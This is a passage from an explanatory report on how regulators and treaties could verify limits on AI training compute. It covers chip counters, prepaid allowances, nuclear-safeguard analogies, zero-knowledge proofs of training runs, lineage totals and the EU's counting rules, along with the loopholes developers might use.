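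Seferis and Fist recommend reviewing the thresholds regularly, although they have an older estimate of threefold progress in mind. To keep up with sixfold progress a year, the regulator would have to lower the rate limit from 1,070 H100s to 178 after one year, 30 after two and 5 after three, at which point the rule would cover a single server.

### Lifetime totals

Pacing works against a window limit because the count resets with each window. A lifetime total includes everything the chips have done since their counters started, so a slow run adds as much to it as a fast one. It is also easy to prove, because each chip needs to supply only its latest reading.

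The drawback of a lifetime total is that ordinary use adds up quickly. An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in five years, so 160 of them would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in that time. If the counters record only hours, the verifier has to assume top speed, and 64 chips would reach the threshold. A lifetime total therefore suits a university or a small company, but not a company with many customers.

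Raising the limit to leave room for serving customers doesn't work well. Rahman cites an estimate that the compute used to run a model over its lifetime is usually within a factor of ten of its training compute. To let a developer train a model with 10^25 FLOP and then use ten times as much to run it, the limit would have to be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer could then use all of that for one forbidden training run.

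*Keep the Future Human* proposes separate limits on training and running a model, which would avoid this problem. Separating them makes sense because training accumulates in the weights and answering questions doesn't, but a plain counter doesn't show how much computation went to each.

**New chips** start with their counters at zero, so a lifetime limit on each chip is useless against a developer that keeps buying more. A limit on the combined reading of all the chips a developer currently owns isn't much better, because the developer can sell the ones with high readings and replace them. It would probably want to replace them within a few years anyway. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, cite an estimate that older chips stop being useful for frontier development 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation launches. The total therefore has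 to include the final reading of every chip the developer has sold or retired.

**Resale** raises the question of who should answer for a used chip's past. If the buyer inherits the full reading, it pays for someone else's work, and few people will want used chips. If the counter goes back to zero, sellers can wipe out their own history. A fairer rule is for the chip to sign a reading when it changes hands:

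**Σ (reading on leaving − reading on arrival) ≤ T, summed over every chip the developer has ever held.**

For a chip that the developer still has, the latest reading replaces the reading on leaving. Suppose a company performs 2 × 10^22 FLOP on a chip and sells it to a laboratory, which performs another 10^22. The counter now reads 3 × 10^22, but each one's total includes only the computation it performed. If a chip disappears, the verifier can treat its reading like any other missing reading and assume the chip ran at top speed.

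This rule doesn't stop the company from selling the laboratory a half-trained model along with the chip. If the laboratory then finished the training, it and the company would each have a modest lifetime total, even though together they had trained a forbidden model.

A lifetime total also misses any computation the chips did before they had counters. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chip designs with built-in security hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development. Until then, a developer could continue a slow run on its old chips without adding to the total.

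### Prepaid allowances

Every honest user will eventually reach a lifetime limit, so somebody has to be able to raise it. One way is to give each chip a prepaid allowance and top it up, much like credit on a phone. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (2024) describes how this could work:

1. The regulator signs a small licence file that contains a chip's identity, a licence number and an allowance of clock cycles, which are ticks of the chip's internal clock.
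2. The chip checks the signature and its own identity. It also checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, so that nobody can use a licence twice.
3. The chip stores the number and counts its clock cycles as it works.
4. When the allowance runs out, the chip looks for another licence and stops if it can't find one.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cites an argument that clock cycles are fairly easy to track, hard to tamper with and a good stand-in for the operations used in training. But like chip-hours, they measure how long the chip has been working, not how hard.

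With prepaid allowances, the regulator doesn't need a proof to know the most compute a developer can have used, because it issued all the licences. The scheme is also stronger than a proof in one respect. A chip without a licence stops before a forbidden training run is complete, whereas a developer that can't prove compliance may already have finished the model.

Whether allowances prevent pacing depends on how the regulator renews them. Suppose a developer with 1,000 H100s receives licences for 10^24 FLOP every month. If the licences never expire, the developer can save them for a year and then use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in under five months. If they expire after a month, the scheme becomes a fixed monthly limit, and the developer can pace its run as before.

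The regulator could cap the total it ever issues to one developer, but this would bring back the problems of a lifetime limit. It could also ask for evidence before each renewal. Petrie and Aarne suggest making new licences conditional on proof that earlier use followed the rules, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes letting the authority also consider current risks. To prevent pacing, the evidence would have to cover what the developer did with its last allowance, not just how much was left.

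Prepaid allowances pose a serious political problem between rival states, because whoever holds the signing key can shut down the other side's chips by refusing to renew their licences. Requiring signatures from both sides doesn't help, because either could still refuse. A state might accept its own regulator having this power, but it is more likely to offer a rival a proof, which wouldn't let the rival shut down any chips.

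### Lessons from nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have long had to consider evaders who are willing to wait. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. A state could divert that much from a declared site in a single action, which the IAEA calls abrupt diversion, or take small amounts that add up to it over an accounting period, which the IAEA calls protracted diversion.

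The traditional inspection goal for a site has two parts, quantity and timeliness. Inspectors aim to establish that no significant quantity has gone missing over the whole accounting period, and they check periodically during the year to rule out an abrupt diversion. For AI chips, a long-term total would serve the quantity goal, and a short window would serve the timeliness goal.

Inspectors look for missing material by calculating a balance, as Burr, Bonner and colleagues, in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards*, explain:

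**missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.**

A material balance rarely comes to exactly zero, even when the plant's operator is honest, because every measurement has some error. A 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, requires the balance to have a standard deviation of at most 2.4 kg. Large plants typically can't achieve this over a year. Their operators can draw up balances more often, so that less material passes through in each period and the error is smaller.

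Frequent tests are much better at catching an abrupt loss, but a yearly test is slightly better at catching a slow one. The yearly test has the same weakness as a calendar-year limit on compute. A state could take half a significant quantity in one year and half in the next, which makes detection less likely, although it has to wait longer for the material.

One alternative is Page's test, which updates a running score P after each period:

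**new P = max(0, old P + x/σ − k).**

Here x is the missing material in the latest period, σ is its standard deviation and k is a fixed deduction. The inspectors raise an alarm when P goes above a threshold h. This is the leaky bucket from network engineering, where missing material fills the bucket, k is the leak and h is the bucket's size.

The choice of k and h determines which kind of diversion the test catches. In this illustration, losses are in units of σ and there are no measurement errors.

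| | k = 0.5, h = 4 | k = 2, h = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Loses 1 unit in every period | Alarm in period 9 | No alarm |
| Loses 4 units in one period, then nothing | No alarm | Alarm at once |

Burr and colleagues therefore suggest running two of these tests together, one with a small k and a large h and the other with a large k and a small h. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy* notes that the greatest sensitivity and the earliest detection can't be achieved at the same time, so no single test can be the best at both.

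If the counters aren't rigged, compute readings contain no measurement error, so random noise doesn't cause false alarms. But a compute limit has to allow for legitimate use, because an honest AI company uses compute every day, whereas an honest nuclear plant should lose no material. The bucket therefore has to leak fast enough for the company to work, and an evader can use compute at that same rate without filling it.

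Even so, a leaky bucket with a slow leak and a large burst allowance handles pacing better than a monthly window. Suppose the parties want to keep every two-year total below 10^24 FLOP. With a 30-day sliding window, they have to set the limit at 4 × 10^22 FLOP, and a developer can never run a larger job than that in a month. With a leaky bucket, they could allow a burst of 5 × 10^23 FLOP plus 2 × 10^22 FLOP every 30 days. A developer could then run one job of half the forbidden size as fast as it liked, and afterwards keep the equivalent of about eight H100s running at top speed.

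Under either rule, a developer that keeps going for much longer than two years will still pass 10^24. To prevent that, the parties would have to stop the leak completely, which would turn the bucket into a lifetime total.

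## How can a proof cap one training run?

A proof can avoid the problems of pacing and window boundaries if it caps the compute used by one training run rather than by a set of chips over a period. The statement is then "this run used at most 10^24 FLOP." A developer that trains at a tenth of the speed takes ten times as long and reaches the same total. The developer can also serve customers on the same chips without using up the limit. Most of the laws and treaty drafts already count compute per training run.

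Chip counters can't supply such a total, so Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues don't use them. In their design, the developer commits to a description of the model, the data and the training procedure, and the total is calculated from that description and the number of training steps. Most of the protocol is for proving that the description is true. The proof covers only runs that the developer declares, so it would still be valid if the developer secretly did a second run.

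### Sealing the run before it starts

Before training, the developer publishes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the underlying data changes. It seals four things:

1. **The specification**, which lists every operation in a training step, the dimensions of the model, the number format, the batch size and the random seed that decides the order of the data.
2. **The training data.**
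3. **The starting weights.**
4. **The claims**, such as a maximum total in FLOP, a maximum number of steps or a promise not to use reinforcement learning.

The limits in the claims are public, but the specification stays private. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that earlier proofs of training don't hide the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public checking program contains it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead use one public program for every model, and it reads the specification as a private input.

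To seal the data and weights with a Merkle tree, the developer hashes each item, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. It can later open one item by showing the hashes on the path to the root, which takes about 30 hashes for a billion items.

### Proving the first step

So far the developer has only declared what it intends to do. To tie the declaration to real work, the verifier picks random examples from the sealed data. The developer trains for one step on them, then proves in zero knowledge that they came from the sealed data and that the step followed the specification. Since the verifier picks the examples after the developer has committed, the developer can't prepare the step in advance.

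During training, the developer publishes hashes of six intermediate results from each layer of the model at every step. The developer links each step's hashes to those of the step before, forming a chain that it can't rewrite later.

The developer could still train something larger on its chips and publish a consistent chain for a small run that never took place. The design therefore includes a network tap, a device that hashes the data passing between the servers. In the stronger version, the verifier owns the tap. In the weaker version, the developer's network cards do the hashing with signed software, which is easier to install, but a well-resourced state may be able to tamper with it.

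### Checking a sample of steps

Proving every step would cost too much, so the verifier checks a random sample. In the version that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues analyse formally, it works like this:

1. Before training, the verifier seals a random seed.
2. When training ends, the verifier signs the last link of the chain.
3. The verifier opens the seed, which determines the steps to check.
4. For each of those steps, the developer reloads the stored weights, runs the step again and proves that the results match the published hashes.

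The order matters because a developer that knew the sample in advance could cheat in the other steps. If the developer can't produce the records for a sampled step, the verifier rejects the proof and doesn't pick another step.

Instead of repeating the whole step, the checking program recalculates 4,605 randomly chosen entries in the result of each large matrix multiplication. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is 0.99^4605, or about 10^-20. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking this sample takes about 82,000 times less work than checking every entry.

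### The running count

The limit enters the proof as a running count:

**F(t) = F(t−1) + F_step(t), with F(t) ≤ maximum.**

F(t) is the total after step t, and F_step(t) is the compute for that step according to the specification. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights and processes 10 million tokens per step. At six operations per weight per token, each step takes 6 × 10^18 FLOP. After 166,666 steps the count is just under 10^24. One more step would take it over the limit, and the developer could not produce a valid proof for that step. (This calculation and the others in this section that no source is named for are illustrations.)

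The total depends only on the specification and the length of the chain, so the verifier can know it without a full proof of every step. Adding to the count and comparing it with the limit takes almost no computation. However, the count is public, so the verifier also learns how much compute the run has used so far.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) does something similar on a smaller scale. Its proofs cover fine-tuning that changes only a small part of the model, and they fail if the developer breaks a declared quota.

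Because F_step comes from the specification, the count is close to the parameter-based estimate described earlier and doesn't depend on how busy the chips were. However, the count will be wrong if the specification is false.

### Three ways to declare too little

A developer can exceed the limit by using a larger model, more data or more steps than it declared. For each of these, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a check that takes little compute.

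**A larger model** doesn't fit the declared dimensions. If the developer has sealed the weights of a wider model, those weights will be in the wrong positions in the Merkle tree, and opening a single weight reveals this. A deeper model has extra layers, so the results at the last declared layer won't match the rest of the training step. The extra layers also add network traffic.

The check on the weights works only if the developer sealed the weights it uses. It could instead seal a small decoy model and train a larger one on the same machines. The decoy would pass the first-step proof, but the traffic in later steps would not match what the decoy should produce. The verifier would depend on the tap to detect the larger model.

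**More data** means that some steps use examples that the developer never sealed. If it trains on α times the declared data, only 1/α of the steps use declared examples. The verifier opens the inputs of Q random steps, and the chance that at least one reveals undeclared data is

**1 − α^(−Q).**

With ten times the declared data, each check has a 10% chance of missing the fraud. Two checks both miss it only 1% of the time, so the verifier catches it with 99% probability. Smaller excesses take more checks:

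| Data used, compared with the declaration | Checks for about 99% detection |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 2 |
| 2 times | 7 |
| 1.1 times | 49 |

This check doesn't catch a developer that trains on the declared data several times, but each extra pass adds steps, which the next check covers.

Training for more steps produces more exchanges between servers, so the verifier compares the number of exchanges the tap recorded with the number of steps in the chain. This needs no cryptographic proof, but it assumes that the servers communicate at every step. DiLoCo may synchronise the servers only once every 500 steps, so the count would not reveal extra steps between synchronisations, and the verifier would have to rely on the sampled step proofs instead. The comparison also needs a rule for crashes, because an honest developer that repeats steps lost in a crash would produce extra exchanges.

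Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these targeted checks would cost $15,000 to $25,000 for a $100 million training run. Checking 500 to 1,000 complete steps, which might be necessary for more general claims about the run, would cost $7 million to $14 million.

### How a single bad step can escape

If a fraction α of all steps is false and the verifier samples k of them, the chance of missing every false step is about

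**(1 − α)^k.**

If 1% of the steps are false, the chance that a sample of 1,000 steps includes none of them is 0.99^1000, or about 4.3 × 10^-5. The guarantee weakens quickly when fewer steps are false. The table assumes a run of 100,000 steps.

| False steps | Chance that 1,000 sampled steps miss them all |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 99% |

For most kinds of cheating, a few false steps hardly matter. To double the total compute with ten false steps out of 100,000, a developer would have to make each one about 10,000 times as large as a normal step, which the tap would easily detect.

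Swapping the weights is a more serious danger. A developer could secretly train a model of the same shape with ten times as much compute, then load its weights into the declared run at step 60,000. Every step would be genuine except the swap, which the verifier would have a 1% chance of sampling. The running count would stay below the limit, even though training the final model took far more compute.

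Proving every step would close this gap. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues mention this upgrade but don't consider it ready. They estimate that a full proof of one step would cost $14,000, so proving 100,000 steps would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget. The upgrade would therefore need a much cheaper method of proof.

Hardware errors cause the opposite problem, because they can easily make an honest developer fail the check. Chips occasionally produce wrong results without reporting a fault, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect roughly 100 to 1,000 such errors in a run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. An error changes the published hash, so the developer can't reproduce that hash when it reruns the step. If 120 errors fall in different steps of a 100,000-step run, a sample of 1,000 steps has a 70% chance of including at least one. But if the verifier allows for occasional errors,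 a dishonest developer can pass off deliberate changes as faults. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave open how to tell the two apart.

### What has been measured so far

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept by about mid-2029, and expect it to slow training by roughly 2% to 10%. So far they have measured only the slowdown from fixing the order in which chips add numbers. That order can change how the chips round, so the developer has to fix it to reproduce a training step exactly. Fixing it slowed training of a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight H100s by 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2% for sequences of 8,192.

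A full proof of one step of Llama 3.1 405B would take about seven hours on 1,024 chips, assuming a proving speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say may be optimistic. They also estimate that each multiplication and addition needs about 90 constraints, the small equations that make up the proof, but the true number could be between 50 and 150.

The riskiest part is proving backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each weight. Nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a complete language model in the chips' own number format. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that proved full training steps for an image-recognition network with 10 million weights, at about 15 minutes per step. Llama 3.1 405B has about 40,000 times as many weights. If backpropagation can't be proved at scale, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would have to redesign the protocol.

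Existing systems are also slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one fine-tuning step for models with 3 to 13 billion weights takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. The estimate of a few percent covers only the slowdown in training. It excludes the time spent making proofs, which the developer does separately and only for a small sample of steps.

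Proofs about running a finished model have become much faster in the past two years, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of verification researchers. The report still lists evidence about training compute as a direction for future research. One of the June protocol's designers has since sought funding to develop it, with a limit on FLOP as the first goal. The proposal, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), says the most likely failure is finding only secure protocols that cost too much or affordable ones that are open to attack.

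### Training that the design doesn't cover

The basic design covers only the pretraining of dense models, which use all their weights for every token. Llama 3.1 405B is one, but many leading models fall outside it for at least one of these reasons:

- **Mixture-of-experts models** choose which parts to use for each token. Kimi K2, for example, has about a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion at a time. The developer would also have to commit to these choices at every step and prove that it followed them.
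- **Reinforcement learning** trains a model partly on its own answers, so the developer can't seal all the data in advance. It could instead seal the random seeds and prove that the model produced those answers. For a compute limit, the count would also have to include the work of generating them. California's threshold includes reinforcement learning, so a proof that covers only pretraining can't show that a model is below it.
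- **Training in several data centres** is harder to monitor because different companies may control the connections. The verifier would have to combine records from several taps, whose clocks may not agree.

The tap also can't capture data that passes between chips inside a single server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think extending the design could solve all of these problems, but they haven't built the extensions.

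Another gap affects even dense models. The commitment fixes the starting weights but doesn't show where they came from. A developer could start from a model that had already taken 10^25 FLOP to train and start the count at zero.

### Training transcripts

Training transcripts offer another way to check a declared run. Shavit's inspection scheme requires a developer to supply one for each fingerprint, containing the settings, the data in the order it was used, and copies of the weights saved during training.

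The developer and the verifier rerun only short segments of the training run, on an isolated cluster that both trust. For each segment, they start from a saved copy of the weights, train on the recorded data and check that the result is close to the next saved copy. The developer initially hands over only hashes of the transcript, so the verifier never has to see the data or the weights directly.

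A transcript can support a compute claim because it contains everything needed to calculate the total, but it is less precise than the running count. A fingerprint taken before the run reached the limit cannot show that the run exceeded it, since the developer could have stopped there. Shavit's method therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the limit. To catch runs of 10^24 FLOP reliably, the parties would have to set the limit at 5 × 10^23 FLOP.

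The greater weakness is that a developer might forge a transcript. Hardware noise can make two runs with the same data and settings produce slightly different results, so the inspector must accept an approximate match, which could let a forged transcript pass. Researchers had already broken earlier schemes of this kind. Shavit left a provably secure version as an open problem and suggested that the developer commit to its data and settings before training. The later design also uses such a commitment but requires an exact match.

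Shavit also considered a developer that reports one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. The proposed remedy would require every run to start from random weights that a known program generates from a short seed. The inspector could then generate the same weights and compare them. A similar rule would help close the gap in the newer design, at least for models trained from scratch.

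Re-running samples may be the more practical method for now. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* tentatively makes it the first choice. Network taps would supply the records, and the checks would be run in isolated rooms. The paper's fallback is zero-knowledge proofs, if they mature.

### Proofs about the finished model

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove training by proving how well the finished model predicts some text. The developer commits to the weights before the verifier picks the text, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit it. The developer then proves how well the model predicts the text without revealing the weights. For the main operations in a model with 13 billion weights, making the proof takes about 131 seconds, however long the model took to train.

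For the same reason, the proof can't support a compute limit. Two developers can reach the same score with very different amounts of compute, especially if one has better algorithms. A poor score doesn't show that a developer used little compute either, because the developer could have committed to an early or deliberately weakened version of the model.

Such proofs might still help to detect swapped weights. In the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer already commits to its weights as training proceeds, so it could also prove the model's score at regular intervals. Swapping in better weights from a secret run would make the score jump suddenly. The developer could hide the jump by blending in the new weights over thousands of steps, but all of those steps would be false, and the proofs of sampled steps would probably expose at least one. This combination is a suggestion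 rather than a published method, and it would need some adaptation because Liang and colleagues assume that the verifier knows the model's architecture, which the design of Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keeps private.

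## Which earlier work counts towards a model's total?

The simplest way round a per-run limit is to stop just below it, save the weights and declare a new run that starts from them. Suppose the limit is 10^24 FLOP. A developer trains a model for 9 × 10^23 FLOP, saves it, and repeats this nine more times. Each of the ten runs has a valid proof that it stayed below the limit, but the final model has taken 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times the limit. (This calculation and the others in this section that no source is named for are illustrations.)

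Unlike pacing, this trick adds no time. Developers already save their weights regularly in case of a crash, so one run can follow another without a pause.

To stop it, the limit has to apply to the model's **lineage total**, which is the compute spent on the model and on the earlier models its weights came from. The second run then starts at 9 × 10^23 FLOP and can add only 10^23. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* words its training limit this way.

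### Linking one run to the next

The proof of a run already commits the developer to its starting weights. For a lineage total, the developer must also prove one of two things about them:

- **The weights are freshly random.** A public program generated them from a short seed, as Shavit suggested. The developer can't hide a trained model in the seed, because a few dozen characters can't encode billions of weights.
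- **The weights are the output of an earlier proved run.** Their hash matches the hash of that run's final weights, and the new count starts at the earlier model's lineage total instead of at zero.

For a model with one parent, the total is

**L(new model) = L(parent) + F(new run),**

where F is the compute for the run, and L(parent) is zero if the run started from random weights. The totals can stay sealed, because the verifier can multiply the parent's seal by the seal of the new run.

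A developer can't escape this rule by changing the weights slightly between runs. Adding a little noise changes the hash, so the weights would be neither random nor the output of a proved run, and the proof would fail. But honest developers also convert weights between runs, for example to store them in a lower precision. The parties need a list of permitted conversions, and the developer has to prove that it used one.

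Downloaded models come with no proof of how much compute was used to train them. The parties could keep a register of public models with a hash and an agreed compute total for each. Llama 3.1 405B would be listed at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so nobody could build on it under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

### When the history branches

Few models have a simple history. Developers merge models, train them on each other's answers and abandon versions that don't work. According to Epoch AI, pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act, but developers now rely heavily on distillation, synthetic data and reasoning training.

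Erben and colleagues propose that a developer count a computation if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates inputs that depend on that model's current state. The developer would leave out any other computation because other models could reuse its result, much like an ordinary dataset.

The EU's rules are partly different. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) don't bind developers, but they set out how the Commission will enforce the AI Act. Their general rule is to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

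| Earlier work | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned experiments | Leave out | Leave out if only people learned from them |
| Models merged by averaging weights | Add, with shared work counted once | Add |
| Models used as parts of a larger one | Count only the largest | Add |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out if the teacher is frozen | Leave out |
| Self-play | Count | Count, under the general rule |
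| Reusable synthetic data | Leave out | Count unless the data is public |

Abandoned experiments can use a lot of compute. Denain and Wu describe the final training run as only the last step of a long process, and say the full cost of developing a model is much higher than the cost of that run. Erben and colleagues still leave abandoned experiments out of a model's total, because they see the lessons from them as a contribution to the field in general, like insights from earlier research.

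A lineage proof makes it safer to exclude abandoned models from the total. If the developer later builds on one, the hash rule adds its compute back. The developer could still train ten complete versions and keep the best, and the other nine wouldn't count. But that probably gains much less than training one version ten times as long, so the exclusion seems reasonable.

Merging usually means averaging the weights of several models. Erben and colleagues count a shared base model once and add each version's separate training. Counting every version in full would overstate the result because merging gives diminishing returns.

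They are more lenient when a developer builds a mixture-of-experts model out of existing models. If ten models took 10^25 FLOP each to train, the combined model counts as 10^25, not 10^26, because it mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They acknowledge that a developer could hide compute this way, but see no evidence yet that anyone will. Treaty drafters have to assume that someone will try, since the method of Seferis and Fist also fails to catch separately trained experts. The Commission counts the compute used to produce all the combined weights, which is the better rule for a proof.

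**Teacher models** are used in distillation, where a new model (the student) learns from the outputs of an older and usually larger one. Both sets of rules leave out the teacher's own training. Erben and colleagues count the teacher's work during the student's training if it is specific to that student. They count both models in full only if the two improve each other during training.

A developer could therefore train a teacher with 10^25 FLOP, never release it, and distil it into a student with a lineage total of 9 × 10^23. A treaty that bans every run above 10^24 would already forbid the teacher. Excluding the teacher's compute from the student's total matters more in the EU, where large models are legal.

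In **self-play**, a model learns from games against itself. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out generation would therefore omit over 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues count generation because the positions were tailored to the model's current ability and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

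Their study also shows that the reuse test can count some steps of a single procedure and exclude others. To train the open model Tülu 405B on preferences, its developers collected answers from several models and had another model grade them. The compute for this step doesn't count, because others could reuse the graded answers. The developers then calculated how likely an earlier copy of Tülu was to give each answer. This calculation counts because its results are useless for any other model. Together with the training itself, it took only about 5 × 10^20 of the roughly 4 × 10^25 FLOP spent on the model.

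To spare developers from tracking such small items, Erben and colleagues let developers leave out operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks for them. They based the 20% on measurement error. Across 23 models, the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, so the geometric mean of the two is about 18% away from either, which they rounded up to 20%.

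Letting developers leave out up to 20% of a model's compute makes sense for a report to a regulator, but less for a limit that someone wants to evade. Measurement errors can go either way, whereas a developer would always use the exemption to lower its total. If it left out the full 20%, its true total could be 1.25 times the limit. The exemption could also cover important work, since DeepSeek-R1's developers spent only about 20% of its compute on the training that improved its reasoning.

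### Does synthetic data count?

Synthetic data is text or other data that a model generates for training. Generating it can take more computation than training on it. Producing a token takes only about a third as much computation as training on it, but developers often throw away most of what they generate. If a developer uses a model the same size as the one being trained to write ten answers and keeps the best one, generating all ten takes about 3.3 times as much computation as training on the one kept. If the developer keeps one answer in a hundred, generation takes about 33 times as much.

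Erben and colleagues give several reasons for leaving the compute used to generate synthetic data out of a model's total. Anyone can store the data and use it for other models. Auditors can't easily tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. The compute behind each example also depends on how many attempts the developer threw away. And a company that generates its own data shouldn't face a stricter count than one that buys the same data. But they note that the introduction to the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

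Under the Commission's approach, which follows the Act, a developer counts all the computation used to generate synthetic data that isn't public, including rejected attempts. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computation for all 100, because it needed all of them to find those ten. Public synthetic data is exempt because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data.

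An industry submission published in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked the Commission to drop this requirement. It argued that developers rarely include a whole synthetic dataset in the final training data, and that isolating the compute used to generate the part they include is technically infeasible.

The Commission's rule largely avoids that problem, because a developer that counts every attempt needs only a record of the whole generation job, not of which attempts it used. But the rule can overstate the total. If a developer trains five models on the same private dataset, all the compute used to generate that dataset counts towards each model.

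The exemption for public data is a bigger weakness. A developer could generate data with a powerful private model, publish it the day before training and leave all the compute used to generate it out of the new model's total. The parties could require that the data had been public for, say, a year, but a developer willing to wait could publish it that far ahead.

### Models that change hands

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Anything the same company, or someone acting on its behalf, does to the model afterwards is part of the same model, even after release. In the EU, one company therefore can't lower a model's total by splitting a run into parts and continuing from saved weights.

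Under a different rule, an independent company that modifies the model normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. The Commission expects a modification that large to change the model significantly. It chose a fraction rather than a fixed number because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model.

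This leaves a gap that a lineage total would close. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, and another trains it further with 2 × 10^24. The final model has taken 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP in total, more than the EU's threshold of 10^25. But the addition is only 22% of the original, so neither company would normally have to notify the Commission.

If eight companies modify a model in turn, each adding just under a third of the compute behind the version it receives, the total can grow almost tenfold, since (4/3)^8 is 9.99. If the rule instead measures each addition against the first model's compute, the total can reach about 3.7 times the original.

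The industry submission objected to an earlier version that also added the two amounts together. It argued that a small company could cross the threshold by making a trivial change to a model just below it, and that developers might avoid minor safety improvements for fear of crossing it. The final section on modified models has no test based on the sum, although the guidelines' annex still tells responsible developers to include the compute used to produce existing weights.

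The objection is fair when crossing the threshold brings heavy legal duties. But a treaty that forbids models above a certain size needs a firm threshold, even if the last step across it was small.

*Key concerns* also points out that the second company may not know how much compute the first one used. In that case, the Commission replaces a third of the original compute with a third of a legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model counts as a systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. For the model above, a third of the true figure would be 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the limit is about 90 times lower if the second company doesn't know that figure.

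With a private proof, the first company could show that its sealed total lies between 8 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP without revealing the exact figure. The second company would use the upper bound for its lineage total and the lower bound for the one-third test.

### Better models from the same total

A model can be more capable than its lineage total indicates, even when that total is correct. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that could let developers stay below a threshold. Their American examples use the limit of 10^26 operations from Executive Order 14110, which was in force when they wrote.

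| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement at about 15% of the original compute | Count fine-tuning above 15% |
| Reusing a model as a teacher | Up to about 10 times less compute | Divide the threshold by 10 |
| Expanding a smaller model | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold to between 2 and 5 × 10^25 |
| Extra computation for each answer | About 100 times less training compute | Add the equivalent training compute |

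The **15% figure** comes from DeepMind's *Chinchilla* experiments, which measured how a language model's loss falls as training compute rises. Pistillo and Villalobos put the random variation in the loss at about 1%, so a fall of 2% is a clear sign of improvement. In their version of the scaling law, loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. The compute therefore has to grow by a factor of

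**0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,**

an increase of 14.4%, which they round up to 15%.

This is the smallest change that shows up in average loss, but a model can gain a dangerous skill without a detectable change in that average. They cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. Their main reason for an exemption is practical, since most fine-tuning uses less than 1% of the original compute and the website Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama.

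The 15% exemption applies to all fine-tuning together. This is essential because, if each round had its own exemption, ten rounds of 14% would multiply the compute by 3.7 without adding anything to the count. A proof that already covers the fine-tuning doesn't need the exemption, because adding a small number to the count takes almost no extra work.

The estimate of a tenfold saving from reuse combines different kinds of evidence. TinyBERT, a student model, is 7.5 times smaller than its teacher. In reinforcement learning, an agent with teachers matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In the plotted language-model experiments, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, which is only a 2.5-fold saving. Ten is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a typical value. One proposal is to regulate any student whose teacher was above the threshold, which would cover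 a teacher that the developer never released, provided the regulator knew about it.

In **model expansion**, a developer copies a small trained model into part of a larger one and continues training. The 20% to 76% range comes mostly from work on small language models such as BERT and GPT-2, and the highest figure is for an image model. In one comparison, the expanded model needed about half the usual compute, and training the small model accounted for 1% of the total. A lineage total would include that 1% and still be about half the usual compute. Expansion therefore works like any other improvement in algorithms, and the parties can deal with it by lowering the limit for everyone.

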